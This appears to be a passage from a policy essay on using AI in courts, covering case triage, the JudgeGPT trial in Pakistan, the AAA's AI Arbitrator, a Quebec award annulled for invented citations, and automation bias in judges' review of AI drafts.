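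Law Gazette reported that the Lady Chief Justice hopes such tools will also flag trials likely to overrun or fall through, and eventually identify cases that deserve priority. In June the government announced in *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* that judges were planning to use AI to find cases ready for trial and group similar hearings.

It is sensible to check whether a case is ready, since a trial that collapses on the first morning wastes a courtroom. But the cases that are most ready are not always the ones that most need to be heard. *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026) explains that national rules in force since 1 October 2026 direct courts to set priorities by the human impact of delay. A case with a vulnerable witness and late medical records may be far from ready and still be the one where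 delay does the most harm. If it is repeatedly postponed, the witness may give up, and the prediction that the trial would collapse will then look correct.

The new rules offer some protection. Three weeks before the trial week, court staff must meet with prosecutors and the witness support unit to review which cases are ready, taking into account anything the defence has submitted.

The pilots have no published results yet. In March, the courts minister listed the criteria for judging them (Sackman, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, 2026). These include less administrative work, more timely and consistent scheduling, fewer scheduling errors and better use of courtrooms. None of the criteria covers what happens to the cases the tool pushes back. In October, the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026) promised up to £5 million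 for human case coordinators in every Crown Court but gave no results for the tool.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

Officials tend to present sorting as the safe use of AI. The Ministry of Justice stressed that AI would play no role in judicial decision-making, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. In October 2026 the senior judges similarly promised, in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that AI would support judicial decisions and not replace them.

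Triage leaves the final ruling to a person, and a bad sorting decision is often easy to reverse if somebody spots it early, but few people are in a position to do so. The loser can appeal against a badly reasoned judgment, whereas the judgment in a case sent down the wrong track is consistent with its thin file, and nobody knows what a full hearing would have uncovered. The driver may conclude that the law favoured the garage.

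A right to object to an AI system's recommendation helps only people who know about the recommendation. The English court service has adopted the principle that people should be able to contest an AI system's outputs (O'Reilly, 2026, *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services*). For triage, that would mean telling both parties which track the software recommended and why, in time for them to ask for another.

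Low appeal rates from the short track are weak evidence that it works, because people with small claims and no lawyer seldom appeal. Retraining the software on short-track rulings could make the sorting worse. If drivers with confused answers always lose there, the software will learn to treat confused answers as a sign of a weak defence.

The remedy is to send a random sample of short-track cases to a full hearing. A judge on the short track would first write a ruling and seal it, and a second judge would then hear the case in full without seeing that ruling. Only the second ruling would bind the parties. Rereading a sample of files, much as the US Board of Veterans' Appeals checked random drafts, would take less work, but it would not uncover evidence that was never put in the file.

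Full hearings are sometimes wrong too, so a disagreement does not prove that the short track was wrong. If the two tracks err independently, at the rates of 15% and 10% used above, and each case has only two possible results, they will disagree in 22% of cases. The short track will be wrong and the hearing right in 13.5% of all cases, and the reverse will happen in 8.5%. The difference of 5 percentage points is the gap between *p* and *h* used in the routing rule. An expert panel therefore has to examine only the cases where the rulings differ, since cases where both are right or both are wrong do not affect the gap.

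The sample has to be fairly large. With 200 cases, the estimate of the gap would typically be off by about 3 points, which is too rough to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 2. With 1,200 cases, the typical error is about 1.3 points. At 200 euros each, those hearings would cost an extra 240,000 euros, plus the panel's time, though some of them should have taken place anyway. A national small claims system could afford this, but a single court probably couldn't. A smaller court could still use 200 cases to catch a serious failure, such as a short track that gets a third of its cases wrong, and could draw more of them from groups it worries about, including people who write badly or have no lawyer.

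The Crown Court needs a different version of this test, because its cases go to trial however the software sorts them. Courts could hide the tool's predictions from schedulers in a random share of cases, then compare those cases with the rest on how long people wait and how often trials collapse. This would also show whether cases marked as unlikely to go ahead collapse less often when schedulers haven't seen the mark.

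## What happens when AI drafts the ruling and a judge signs it?

In triage the judge still writes the ruling, while in draft and sign-off the AI system writes the first version. How much the system contributes depends on what the judge gives it. In the dispute over the 900-euro repair, a judge might decide that the driver owes 600 euros because the garage fitted the wrong part, and ask the system to put that into proper form. Or the judge might hand over the whole file before forming any view and get back a proposed sum with reasons. The largest experiment so far with AI in working courts mostly involved help with research and wording. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body that runs arbitrations, has built a system that also proposes the result.

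### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In 2024 it had 2.26 million pending cases, 82% of them in the trial courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) test JudgeGPT, an AI assistant they built with the country's judiciary, on 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of all trial judges. The assistant has the same name as the paper by Ferrari and colleagues.

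A judge types a question or pastes a text into the chatbot. The software turns the request into search terms and searches 128,292 court rulings and 943 statutes, split into passages of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It ranks the passages by keyword match and adds the top ten to the judge's request. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family then writes the answer, under a standing instruction to cite only the cases supplied. Footnotes let the judge open the passage behind each citation.

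This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented citations easy to catch but helps less with missing ones. If a precedent states the same principle in different words, a keyword search may rank it too low to reach the model, and the judge will see no footnote pointing to it.

The researchers assigned the judges at random to three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT and a course on using it, which had six 90-minute evening lectures and exercises in research, summarising, drafting and checking. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group took the general course and got no AI assistant. The first group was larger than the others because demand for the JudgeGPT course was high and the judicial academy wanted more judges on it.

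| | JudgeGPT and targeted course | JudgeGPT and general course | General course only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Logins per judge after 40 weeks | Nearly 60 | About 20 | No access |
| Prompts per judge after 40 weeks | Over 200 | Under 50 | No access |
| Judgment text flagged as AI-written | About 24% | About 44% | 15% |
| Later judgment rated better than an earlier one | About 59% | About 82% | 42% |

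The last two rows come from a much smaller set of judges, and the figures for the middle group are very imprecise.

Training clearly made judges use JudgeGPT more, but use later fell. In March 2025, the busiest month, 692 people used it. In May 2026 only 234 did, out of 1,531 registered accounts. Some may have moved to commercial chatbots. Many control judges also used AI. In a survey about three months after the courses, 55% of the control group said they often used generative AI. The targeted course and access to JudgeGPT raised that share by 13 percentage points.

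### What the judges asked for

Mehmood and colleagues used an LLM to classify the judges' conversations with JudgeGPT. For the average judge, 40% were general legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff has to appear in person to file a family suit, and 12% were searches for particular cases or statutes. In 17% the judge wanted to improve an existing text, and in 15% the judge wanted a new one, such as a judgment or a letter.

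In 8% of conversations, judges asked how to decide the case in front of them. One judge described two brothers fighting over a business that may have belonged to their late father, and ended by asking, "what should be the fate of case?"

A separate classification sorted the conversations by who was making the choices. In about 18%, the judge left the result, the reasoning or the substance of the opinion to JudgeGPT, with little guidance beyond the facts. In another 17%, the judge had already decided everything and wanted it put into words. JudgeGPT was therefore mainly a research and writing aid. Some judges had it draft whole rulings, but those requests make up only part of the 15% that asked for new text, and the chats don't show how many of those drafts a judge signed.

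The targeted course moved judges towards editing and summarising. They asked fewer general legal questions, which the course had warned were especially likely to produce made-up answers. The AI detector's results are consistent with this shift. If the figure of 44% is roughly right, judges without the targeted course used JudgeGPT less but let AI write more of their judgments.

### Did the courts finish more cases?

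Districts finished more cases where more judges had JudgeGPT and the targeted course. In the median district, a fifth of the judges belonged to the first group trained, in March 2024. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that such a district finished 1,848 more cases that year than it otherwise would have, or 6.3% of the average of about 29,200.

Pakistan publishes case counts by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts. They checked whether districts where a larger share of judges trained in March 2024 improved more that year, relative to their own earlier years. They estimated the gain from training every judge in a district at 9,239 cases, a fifth of which is 1,848.

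The comparison cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the training, because the two groups that took the general course started in February 2025, after the court data end. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reported that most of the gains disappear without training. That is true of how much judges used JudgeGPT, but nobody has measured whether the same holds for finished cases.

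The study was also only partly randomised. The researchers randomised judges who had volunteered, but they did not control how many volunteered in each district. Districts with more volunteers might have been speeding up anyway, although the districts looked similar beforehand. Courts nationwide also closed about 5 million cases in 2024, up from 3.3 million in 2023, so the researchers were looking for a 6% effect during a 50% increase. Their preregistered plan did not list court records among the outcomes, because they did not yet have them.

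The size of the effect is the hardest part to believe. With an average of 20 judges per district, 9,239 extra cases a year is 38.5 a month for each trained judge, on top of the usual 115. But in the first six months, when almost all the accounts belonged to the judges trained in March, each judge had only about ten conversations a month with JudgeGPT, so every conversation would have had to lead to nearly four extra finished cases.

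Working hours support the same conclusion. The judges reported spending about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing. If they work a 40-hour week and JudgeGPT saves time only on those tasks, the time spent on them per case would have to fall by more than 60%. The course might have made judges more efficient in other ways, or they might have shared what they learned with colleagues, though the researchers found no sign of that.

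The paper's summary table also gives impossible values for the share of a district's judges who took the course. A share cannot be more than 1, but the table lists a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. The median is 0.20, which matches the figure behind the 1,848 cases, so this seems to be the variable the researchers used. The high values may be a misprint. If they aren't, a few districts with impossible values could account for much of the result. The effect stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time, which is somewhat reassuring.

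JudgeGPT and the course may well have helped courts finish more cases, but the 6.3% figure is too uncertain to use in planning a court system.

### Is it worth the money?

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves $38.50. They assume ten judges who each decide 115 cases a month, or 1,150 together. If JudgeGPT lets each judge decide 38.5 more cases a month, eight judges could handle the same load. Cutting two salaries of $12,323 each saves $24,646 a year, and running JudgeGPT for eight judges costs $624. That leaves $24,022, which is 38.5 times the cost of the tool. If the tool cost $20 a month per user instead of $6.50, the ratio would be 11.8.

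No court cut any judges, and the researchers describe the figure as a benchmark for the value of the extra capacity. The figure also leaves out the pay of everyone who built JudgeGPT, maintained it or supported its users.

The doubts about the 6.3% matter less here because the tool costs only $78 a year per judge to run, which a gain of less than 1% in a judge's output would cover. A court that already had a working tool could reasonably keep it on much weaker evidence than this. Building one and training a whole judiciary to use it would call for stronger evidence, because more money is at risk.

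### Were the rulings any good?

Appeals barely changed: the average was about 19 per 1,000 finished cases, and the estimated fall in the median district was less than 0.2. These figures cover only appeals heard by other judges within the district courts. Higher courts may take years to decide theirs, so nobody yet knows whether they will overturn more of the rulings. Because 98% of cases produce no appeal, a fair number of extra mistakes could also go unchallenged.

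About 4,000 judgments submitted through the courses provided a more direct measure of quality. An LLM, GPT-5-mini, compared earlier and later judgments by the same judge. It rated the later one better 42% of the time in the control group and about 59% of the time among judges who had used JudgeGPT and taken the targeted course. The difference is only marginally significant, and judges may have chosen to submit work they were proud of.

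An LLM's opinion of a judgment can be worthless, as Karp and colleagues found when GPT-4o gave high marks to judgments that had failed a Polish exam. Mehmood and colleagues checked their model's scores by having two Pakistani lawyers compare 90 pairs of judgments without knowing which was the later one. Leaving out ties, the lawyers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the model 71% of the time, while chance would give 50%. So the score does capture something that lawyers recognise. But the lawyers were judging clarity, the presentation of facts and the quality of the reasoning. Clear prose is what LLMs are best at, and a ruling can do well on all three criteria and still reach the wrong result.

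Judgments in the control group cited about seven statutes and precedents on average. Judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted course cited an estimated three or so fewer, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true change could be anything from zero to a large drop. It is therefore too early to say that legal argument did not get weaker.

The experiment did not test whether the judges decided correctly. Testing that would require a panel to decide a sample of the same files again without seeing the rulings. The published results also do not report how long the parties waited or whether judges opened the footnotes, although Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify any references the AI supplies.

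### Drafting in the United States

Courts in California and Florida have been trying out drafting tools. A 2026 Northwestern survey asked a sample of 502 federal judges about AI, and 112 replied. Because the other 390 did not reply, the share of the sample using any particular tool could fall anywhere in a range 78 percentage points wide. The non-respondents are unlikely to be all users or all non-users, but judges interested in AI were probably more inclined to reply.

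Figures on judges' use of AI also depend on what counts as use. A judge who has a system find precedents or summarise a long motion still has to work out the answer and write it down, but one who asks for a draft ruling starts from the system's answer. A figure that combines these uses is a poor measure of how many rulings begin as AI drafts.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has gone further than any of this, at least in theory. On 3 November 2025 it launched an AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes without live witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It had trained the system on its own past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts.

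Under the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the claimant files online and pays $2,500, which covers the human arbitrator's fee. The other side has ten business days to respond and can refuse to take part. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the parties had already agreed to bring it to the AAA.

If both sides agree, the claimant has ten business days to submit its evidence and arguments, the respondent has ten to answer and the claimant has ten more to reply. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and both sides can correct the summaries. The system also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's list, and a party can object to the choice.

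The parties do not see the next stage. According to the American Arbitration Association's web page for the system, *AI Arbitrator*, the AI sets out the key issues and the human edits them. The AI then analyses each issue, takes the human's comments and drafts an award. The human can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The parties then have ten business days to point out clerical or arithmetical errors, but the arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision.

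The AAA is not consistent about who decides. On its web page, it promises that the AI "does not make case decisions on its own". Under its rules, however, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human reviews, validates and finalises. The rules seem more accurate, because the AI gives the first full answer on who should win, although the human steps in before there is a draft and so does more than sign it.

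The timetable also limits how closely the arbitrator can review the draft. The award is due within five business days of the end of the parties' feedback, and the AAA grants extensions only in exceptional circumstances. That may be enough time for a small dispute over an unpaid invoice, but it is tight for a file with hundreds of pages of site records. An arbitrator who is short of time can finish soonest by leaving the draft unchanged.

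### Savings without any awards

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises results 20 to 25% faster and 35 to 45% cheaper. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from October 2025, before the launch, gives similar figures and attributes them to "early testing". Xira reported that arbitrators in the tests said they got through case materials 30 to 50% faster than usual.

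Those numbers did not come from real cases. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the AI Arbitrator had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA published two pieces about the system in May and June 2026, but neither mentions an award or gives a number of cases.

The slow start is not surprising, because by the time a dispute reaches arbitration, one side usually owes the other money and has little reason to want a faster ruling. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, a law firm's note on the launch, adds that a party might later argue that the tribunal exceeded its powers by relying on AI. Companies could avoid the first problem by writing the AI Arbitrator into their contracts before any dispute arises, but such contracts take time to produce disputes.

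Even if the system works perfectly, it cannot save much time by speeding up the arbitrator. If everyone uses the full periods and nobody asks for an extension, the procedure takes 45 business days plus the feedback stage, and 40 of those days are allotted to the parties. The AI could, however, help the parties write faster.

### When does checking take as long as writing?

An AI draft doesn't remove the work of reading the file or making up one's mind. It replaces the writing, and adds the work of checking what the machine wrote. Let *w* be the time a judge needs to write a ruling, *v* the time to read and check a draft, and *q* the share of drafts so bad that the judge has to start again. A draft saves time on average when

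*v* + *q*·*w* < *w*, or equivalently *v* < (1 − *q*)·*w*.

Suppose that in the repair case a judge needs 40 minutes to read the file, 20 to decide and 60 to write the ruling. Assume also that checking an AI draft takes 25 minutes and that 15% of drafts are unusable.

| Minutes per case | No AI | Draft, fully checked | Draft, skimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Deciding | 20 | 20 | 0 |
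| Reading and checking the draft | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Writing, or rewriting bad drafts | 60 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 94 | 10 |

The careful judge saves 26 minutes per case, or about 22%, and can decide roughly 28% more cases in the same hours. If checking took more than 51 minutes, the judge would be slower with the draft than without it.

How long a judge needs to check an AI draft depends on the kind of mistake in it. Invented legal authorities, which have already led courts to withdraw rulings, are quick to find. Omissions take longer. If the draft in a dispute with a garage overlooks a message in which the garage admitted the fault, only a judge who knows the file well will notice.

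Drafts therefore help most when the judge knows the answer early and the writing is long and repetitive, as in the Stuttgart diesel appeals, and least when the ruling is short or depends on a close reading of disputed facts. In those harder cases, a judge may do better to decide first and have the AI write up the decision, because checking a text against one's own conclusion is easier than reconstructing one the AI reached. The targeted course in Pakistan pushed judges toward this approach.

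Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* discusses how arbitrators can check an AI's output and still save time. Part of the AAA's answer is to have the parties check the AI's summary of their own case. They know the file better than anyone and have a strong reason to look for mistakes. But their lawyers will charge for the work, and the parties never see the draft award, where a mistake would hurt them most. Showing them the draft before the arbitrator signs would catch more errors, but it would add another round of argument and probably use up most of the time saved.

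*The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion piece on the American Arbitration Association's website, dismisses the worry that arbitrators will simply approve whatever the AI writes. It predicts that they will be "extra vigilant" because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true of the first few awards, but an arbitrator who has signed 200 sound drafts in a row will find it harder to check the next one for errors. In the table above, the judge who gives in to automation bias finishes twelve cases in the time a judge without AI needs for one.

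## When does a judge's signature mean that the judge decided?

A signature on a ruling shows who is responsible for it, but not whether that person worked through the file or approved a draft in ten minutes. Courts rarely have to find out which happened, but in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the losing side argued that an arbitrator had let AI make part of the decision.

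### An award that cited cases nobody could find

Centre de Santé Osman, a care provider in Montreal, sought about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority for beds it said were available but not paid for from 2019 to 2022. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under a national agreement, Osman had 90 days from then to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers, sent one in August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

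Jeanniot cited a law article, three court rulings and an earlier arbitration award to show that a contract can set such a deadline, but none of them existed. The rulings' reference numbers belonged to unrelated cases. The award's number resembled that of a real decision, but that decision concerned a deadline in a statute.

ARIHQ and Osman asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award. They argued, among other things, that it violated public policy because Quebec law forbids people to change limitation periods by contract. The court rejected this argument. A court reviewing an arbitration award may not reopen the merits, so even a mistake about a public-policy rule doesn't justify annulment unless the outcome itself conflicts with fundamental principles, and this outcome did not. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that required a builder to give notice of a claim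 within 120 days, so Jeanniot could have cited a real case for much the same point.

The argument about AI succeeded. Quebec's code of procedure allows a court to annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure, and Justice Martin Sheehan held that this procedure requires the chosen arbitrator to decide in person. The parties had picked Jeanniot from a list of ten names and were entitled to his judgment. Writing the reasons is part of that judgment, because people who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was wrong. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion.

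Every authority that Jeanniot relied on in his own analysis was fictitious. Sheehan thought it "inevitable" to conclude that Jeanniot had delegated his power to decide and had failed to check the result. The health authority objected that no expert had shown that Jeanniot used AI, but because this was a civil case, the court only had to find it more likely than not that he had.

Sheehan did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. They may use research assistants, clerks and translators, and he saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. An award might survive if the AI's part was minimal or concerned a less important issue. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the ruling as apparently the first by a state court to set aside an AI-drafted award, and as likely to interest courts elsewhere because the Quebec provision closely follows the international rules on arbitration.

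Jeanniot gives a different account. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, a law firm's note on the case, he told Global Arbitration Review that he had assessed the facts and written the award himself. He said he asked a legal AI tool for extra authorities only afterwards, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning", and admitted that he had not checked them.

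If this is true, the AI only added false support to a decision Jeanniot had already made. Invented citations prove that nobody looked them up, but they are weak evidence of who chose the result. Looking for them would also miss worse behaviour, such as an arbitrator letting AI decide the whole case and then spending half an hour verifying the citations.

Annulling the award was still reasonable. The written reasons were the parties' only evidence that Jeanniot had considered their arguments properly, and, as Sheehan noted, looking for real cases might have changed his mind. But the parties, whose dispute began in 2021, now have to start again with a new arbitrator, who could well reach the same result.

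### Two court orders that skipped review

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A defence lawyer pointed out that his opinion misstated the outcomes of several cases and quoted passages that did not appear in them. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that are not in the law.

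Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges what had happened and published their letters in October 2025. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, which his chambers did not allow, and had told no one. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a drafting assistant. Each said the draft had gone out before the usual review in chambers.

People who read a federal court's order assume that a clerk has checked the citations and that the judge has approved the final text. In these two cases, they were wrong. On these accounts, neither judge read a persuasive draft closely and was fooled by it, and Neals may not even have known that there was any AI output to check.

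Neals then put his ban on AI in writing, and Wingate now requires a second reviewer and printed copies of the cited cases. These measures should catch invented quotations, but they would do little to catch a draft that cites only real cases and omits the one message that should have decided the dispute.

In both cases, lawyers on the losing side noticed the errors within about three weeks. The driver in the 900-euro repair dispute probably has no lawyer and might never learn that a case cited in the judgment doesn't exist.

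### Why review weakens as drafts improve

Automation bias can lead a judge to follow a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it in the file, or to miss a problem because the system did not mention it. Draft rulings make both errors more likely. A draft that orders the driver to pay 900 euros suggests an answer, and if it leaves out the garage's admission that it fitted the wrong part, the judge has no reason to look for it.

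Better drafts are harder to review carefully, because a reviewer who rarely finds an error stops expecting one. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Reading a judgment is a very different task, but a judge faces a similar problem when only one draft in a hundred is bad.

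Fluent prose makes errors in an AI's draft ruling harder for a judge to notice. Readers often take clumsy writing as a sign of careless thinking, and a bad ruling by a tired human may have visible gaps. An LLM's prose is equally smooth whether or not it gets the evidence right. At first glance, the three AI judgments looked legally sound to the Polish examiners who went on to fail them.

Judges are also short of time. In the speech *AI and Civil Justice*, Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, cites a study which found that Brazilian judges make an average of nine decisions per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 53 minutes for each decision. In the repair example, a judge needed 94 minutes to check the AI's draft properly.

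It doesn't follow that better drafts lead to worse rulings. Let *e* be the share of drafts with a serious mistake and *s* the share of those mistakes that the judge catches. If the judge never spoils a good draft, the residual error, meaning the share of cases still wrong after review, is

*r* = *e*(1 − *s*).

The figures below are invented, but they show how *r* can move as the drafts improve and the judge grows less alert.

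| Drafts with a serious mistake | Mistakes the judge catches | Rulings still wrong | Rulings the judge corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 4.0% | 16.0% |
| 5% | 60% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 4% | 40% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Between the second and third rows, the rulings get slightly worse even though the drafts get slightly better, because the judge's attention falls faster than the error rate. The rulings are most accurate in the last row, but the judge corrects only one in 500 of them, so it is hard to say that a human decided those cases.

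### What happens when professionals review machine advice?

Some of the clearest evidence of automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers can compare answers with a known diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

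| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This is worrying for courts because judges who can resist a bad draft may have learned to do so over years of deciding cases without one. The radiologists also had the scan in front of them, while a judge who skims a draft may never open the evidence.

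People don't always favour advice from machines, however. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants who received a prediction before making a personnel decision were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. Deference may therefore be a problem with advice in general, including a clerk's advice to a judge.

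Most of the evidence on real judges concerns risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will flee or reoffend. The difficulty there seems to be that the scores influence judges too little rather than too much. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and describes the measured effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions as modest or nonexistent. Many judges apparently look at the score and decide much as they would have anyway.

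That is only partly reassuring for draft rulings. Ignoring a score takes no extra work, because the judge has to make and explain the decision either way, but rejecting a draft means spending an hour writing another one. A draft also supplies the reasoning, which a score leaves to the judge. The trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan is more relevant to drafts, but it did not measure how often judges caught mistakes in what the AI wrote. An experiment that gave working judges complete drafts, some with hidden errors, would be much more useful than another study of scores.

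### Does the public mind how closely the judge looks?

Courts depend on people accepting rulings they dislike, and people accept them more readily when they think the procedure was fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether a machine judge would weaken that acceptance. They gave 1,710 Americans a short story about John Smith, who either wanted a refund for a camera with a smudged lens, asked for bail on a drugs charge, or was awaiting sentencing for manslaughter. John lost in every story, but the stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he got a hearing, and whether anyone could trace how the decision was made.

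On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. The gap did not differ significantly between the camera dispute and the manslaughter sentence, although most people would expect machines to be more acceptable in small disputes. A second experiment with 5,086 people used only the bail story and found a gap of 0.58. In that experiment, a hearing raised the ratings by 0.29 points and a traceable decision raised them by 0.30, for both humans and algorithms. An algorithm that offers a hearing and a traceable decision might therefore seem about as fair as a human judge who offers neither.

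The participants' other answers suggest that they objected to the algorithm mainly because they thought it less accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether it had understood John's point of view mattered less. If so, the gap may shrink as people see AI systems perform well, though opinions about a fictional John are a limited guide to how people feel when they lose a real case.

In draft and sign-off, a human at least reviews the machine's work. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) added that arrangement in two further experiments with 7,651 participants, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration cases. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation before making the final decision. Adding the human closed the fairness gap, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation.

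The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice in the Dutch law journal NJB of a seminar on the research, adds that the gap between human and robot courts was smaller among Black participants than among white ones. These differences may arise because people who expect less fairness from human judges see less benefit in adding one, but these results alone can't confirm that.

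Chen and colleagues worry that courts could use this for "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. The repair example shows the incentive. A judge who skims the draft in 10 minutes may gain as much public approval as one who checks it for 94, and can decide nine times as many cases. Public trust is therefore poor evidence that review works, and a court that defends its sign-off procedure with satisfaction surveys has not shown that its judges are deciding the cases.

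Results from other studies are less uniform. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI system or both together. Participants rated the AI's decision less fair and the joint decision about as fair as the human's. Each group was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a small difference between the joint and human decisions.

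In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) used stories about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Fully automated decisions scored lowest and machine predictions with a lot of human involvement scored highest, so the amount of human work did seem to matter in that study. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier research, describes a study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but still less fair than purely human ones. In another study in the review, people thought algorithms were fairer than humans for high-impact decisions in justice and health. The results seem to depend a lot on how a study describes the machine and the task.

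It also matters which part of the work the machine does. *Algorithms in the Court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2023) asked people about four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing the decision and carrying it out. Respondents generally found algorithms fairest in the gathering stage, and those with legal jobs were more critical than others of automation in the final stage. The survey was exploratory, but it fits Sheehan's distinction in Quebec between help with research and handing over the decision. A draft ruling covers at least two of the four stages, analysis and choice. A court that tells the parties only that it "used AI" leaves out what they care about most, which is which stages the AI handled.

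### From author to editor

Lord Briggs, the Supreme Court justice, expects free AI tools to bring a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people without lawyers. He thinks that using AI to help judges with research, summaries and spelling would not speed them up nearly enough, so there will be pressure to let AI decide cases and write the judgments. He asks whether people would still be getting the human judge they expect if the judge only approved the AI's plan and reviewed its draft.

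Briggs considers this a "democratic question", which the public should answer because it pays for judges. He guesses that most taxpayers would let a robot settle a dispute about a second-hand kettle but would want a human if they could lose their home, their liberty or access to their children. Whatever the public chooses, he wants courts to be completely open about what the AI does.

That openness matters more than exactly where the line is drawn. A person who agrees to a quick machine ruling in a dispute over a kettle has lost little, but a person who thinks a judge weighed the evidence, when the judge read only a summary, has been misled even if the result is right. Courts can examine what determined a decision, whoever formally made it, as the EU's Court of Justice did for credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment, but somebody first has to know that there is a reason to look.

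Briggs also asks how good reviewing would be for "developing, or even maintaining," judges' skills. The mammography results suggest that this matters, because the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong advice. Today's judges learned by deciding cases themselves. If their successors spend twenty years approving drafts, they may be worse at noticing when one is wrong, and the decline would be hard to see because the drafts would keep most rulings at an acceptable standard. Courts could reduce the risk by having every judge decide some cases without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand.

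In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) sees human-AI hybrids as a greater threat to judging than full automation. Writing about construction disputes in England, he argues that the state should enforce a ruling, even an accurate one, only if a person can answer for it. That person must have formed the judgment and be willing to defend it. He doesn't mean that judges must be liable for their mistakes, since the law generally protects them from being sued.

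On this view, the damage starts before the draft. An AI summary already selects which delays and notices matter and how to phrase each side's case, and the adjudicator then thinks within that frame. After enough plausible summaries and drafts, the adjudicator has less reason to reconstruct the dispute and turns from an author into an editor or a "mere publisher". Meliniotis adds that once AI becomes more accurate, institutions that accept this will find it hard to explain why they need the human at all.

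He would therefore let AI do clerical work and, at most, help express conclusions the decision-maker has already reached alone. He would not let it summarise submissions, identify issues or weigh evidence. He also doubts the American Arbitration Association's safeguard of asking the parties to confirm the AI's summary of their case, because opponents seldom agree on anything and the institution will be under pressure to hurry them.

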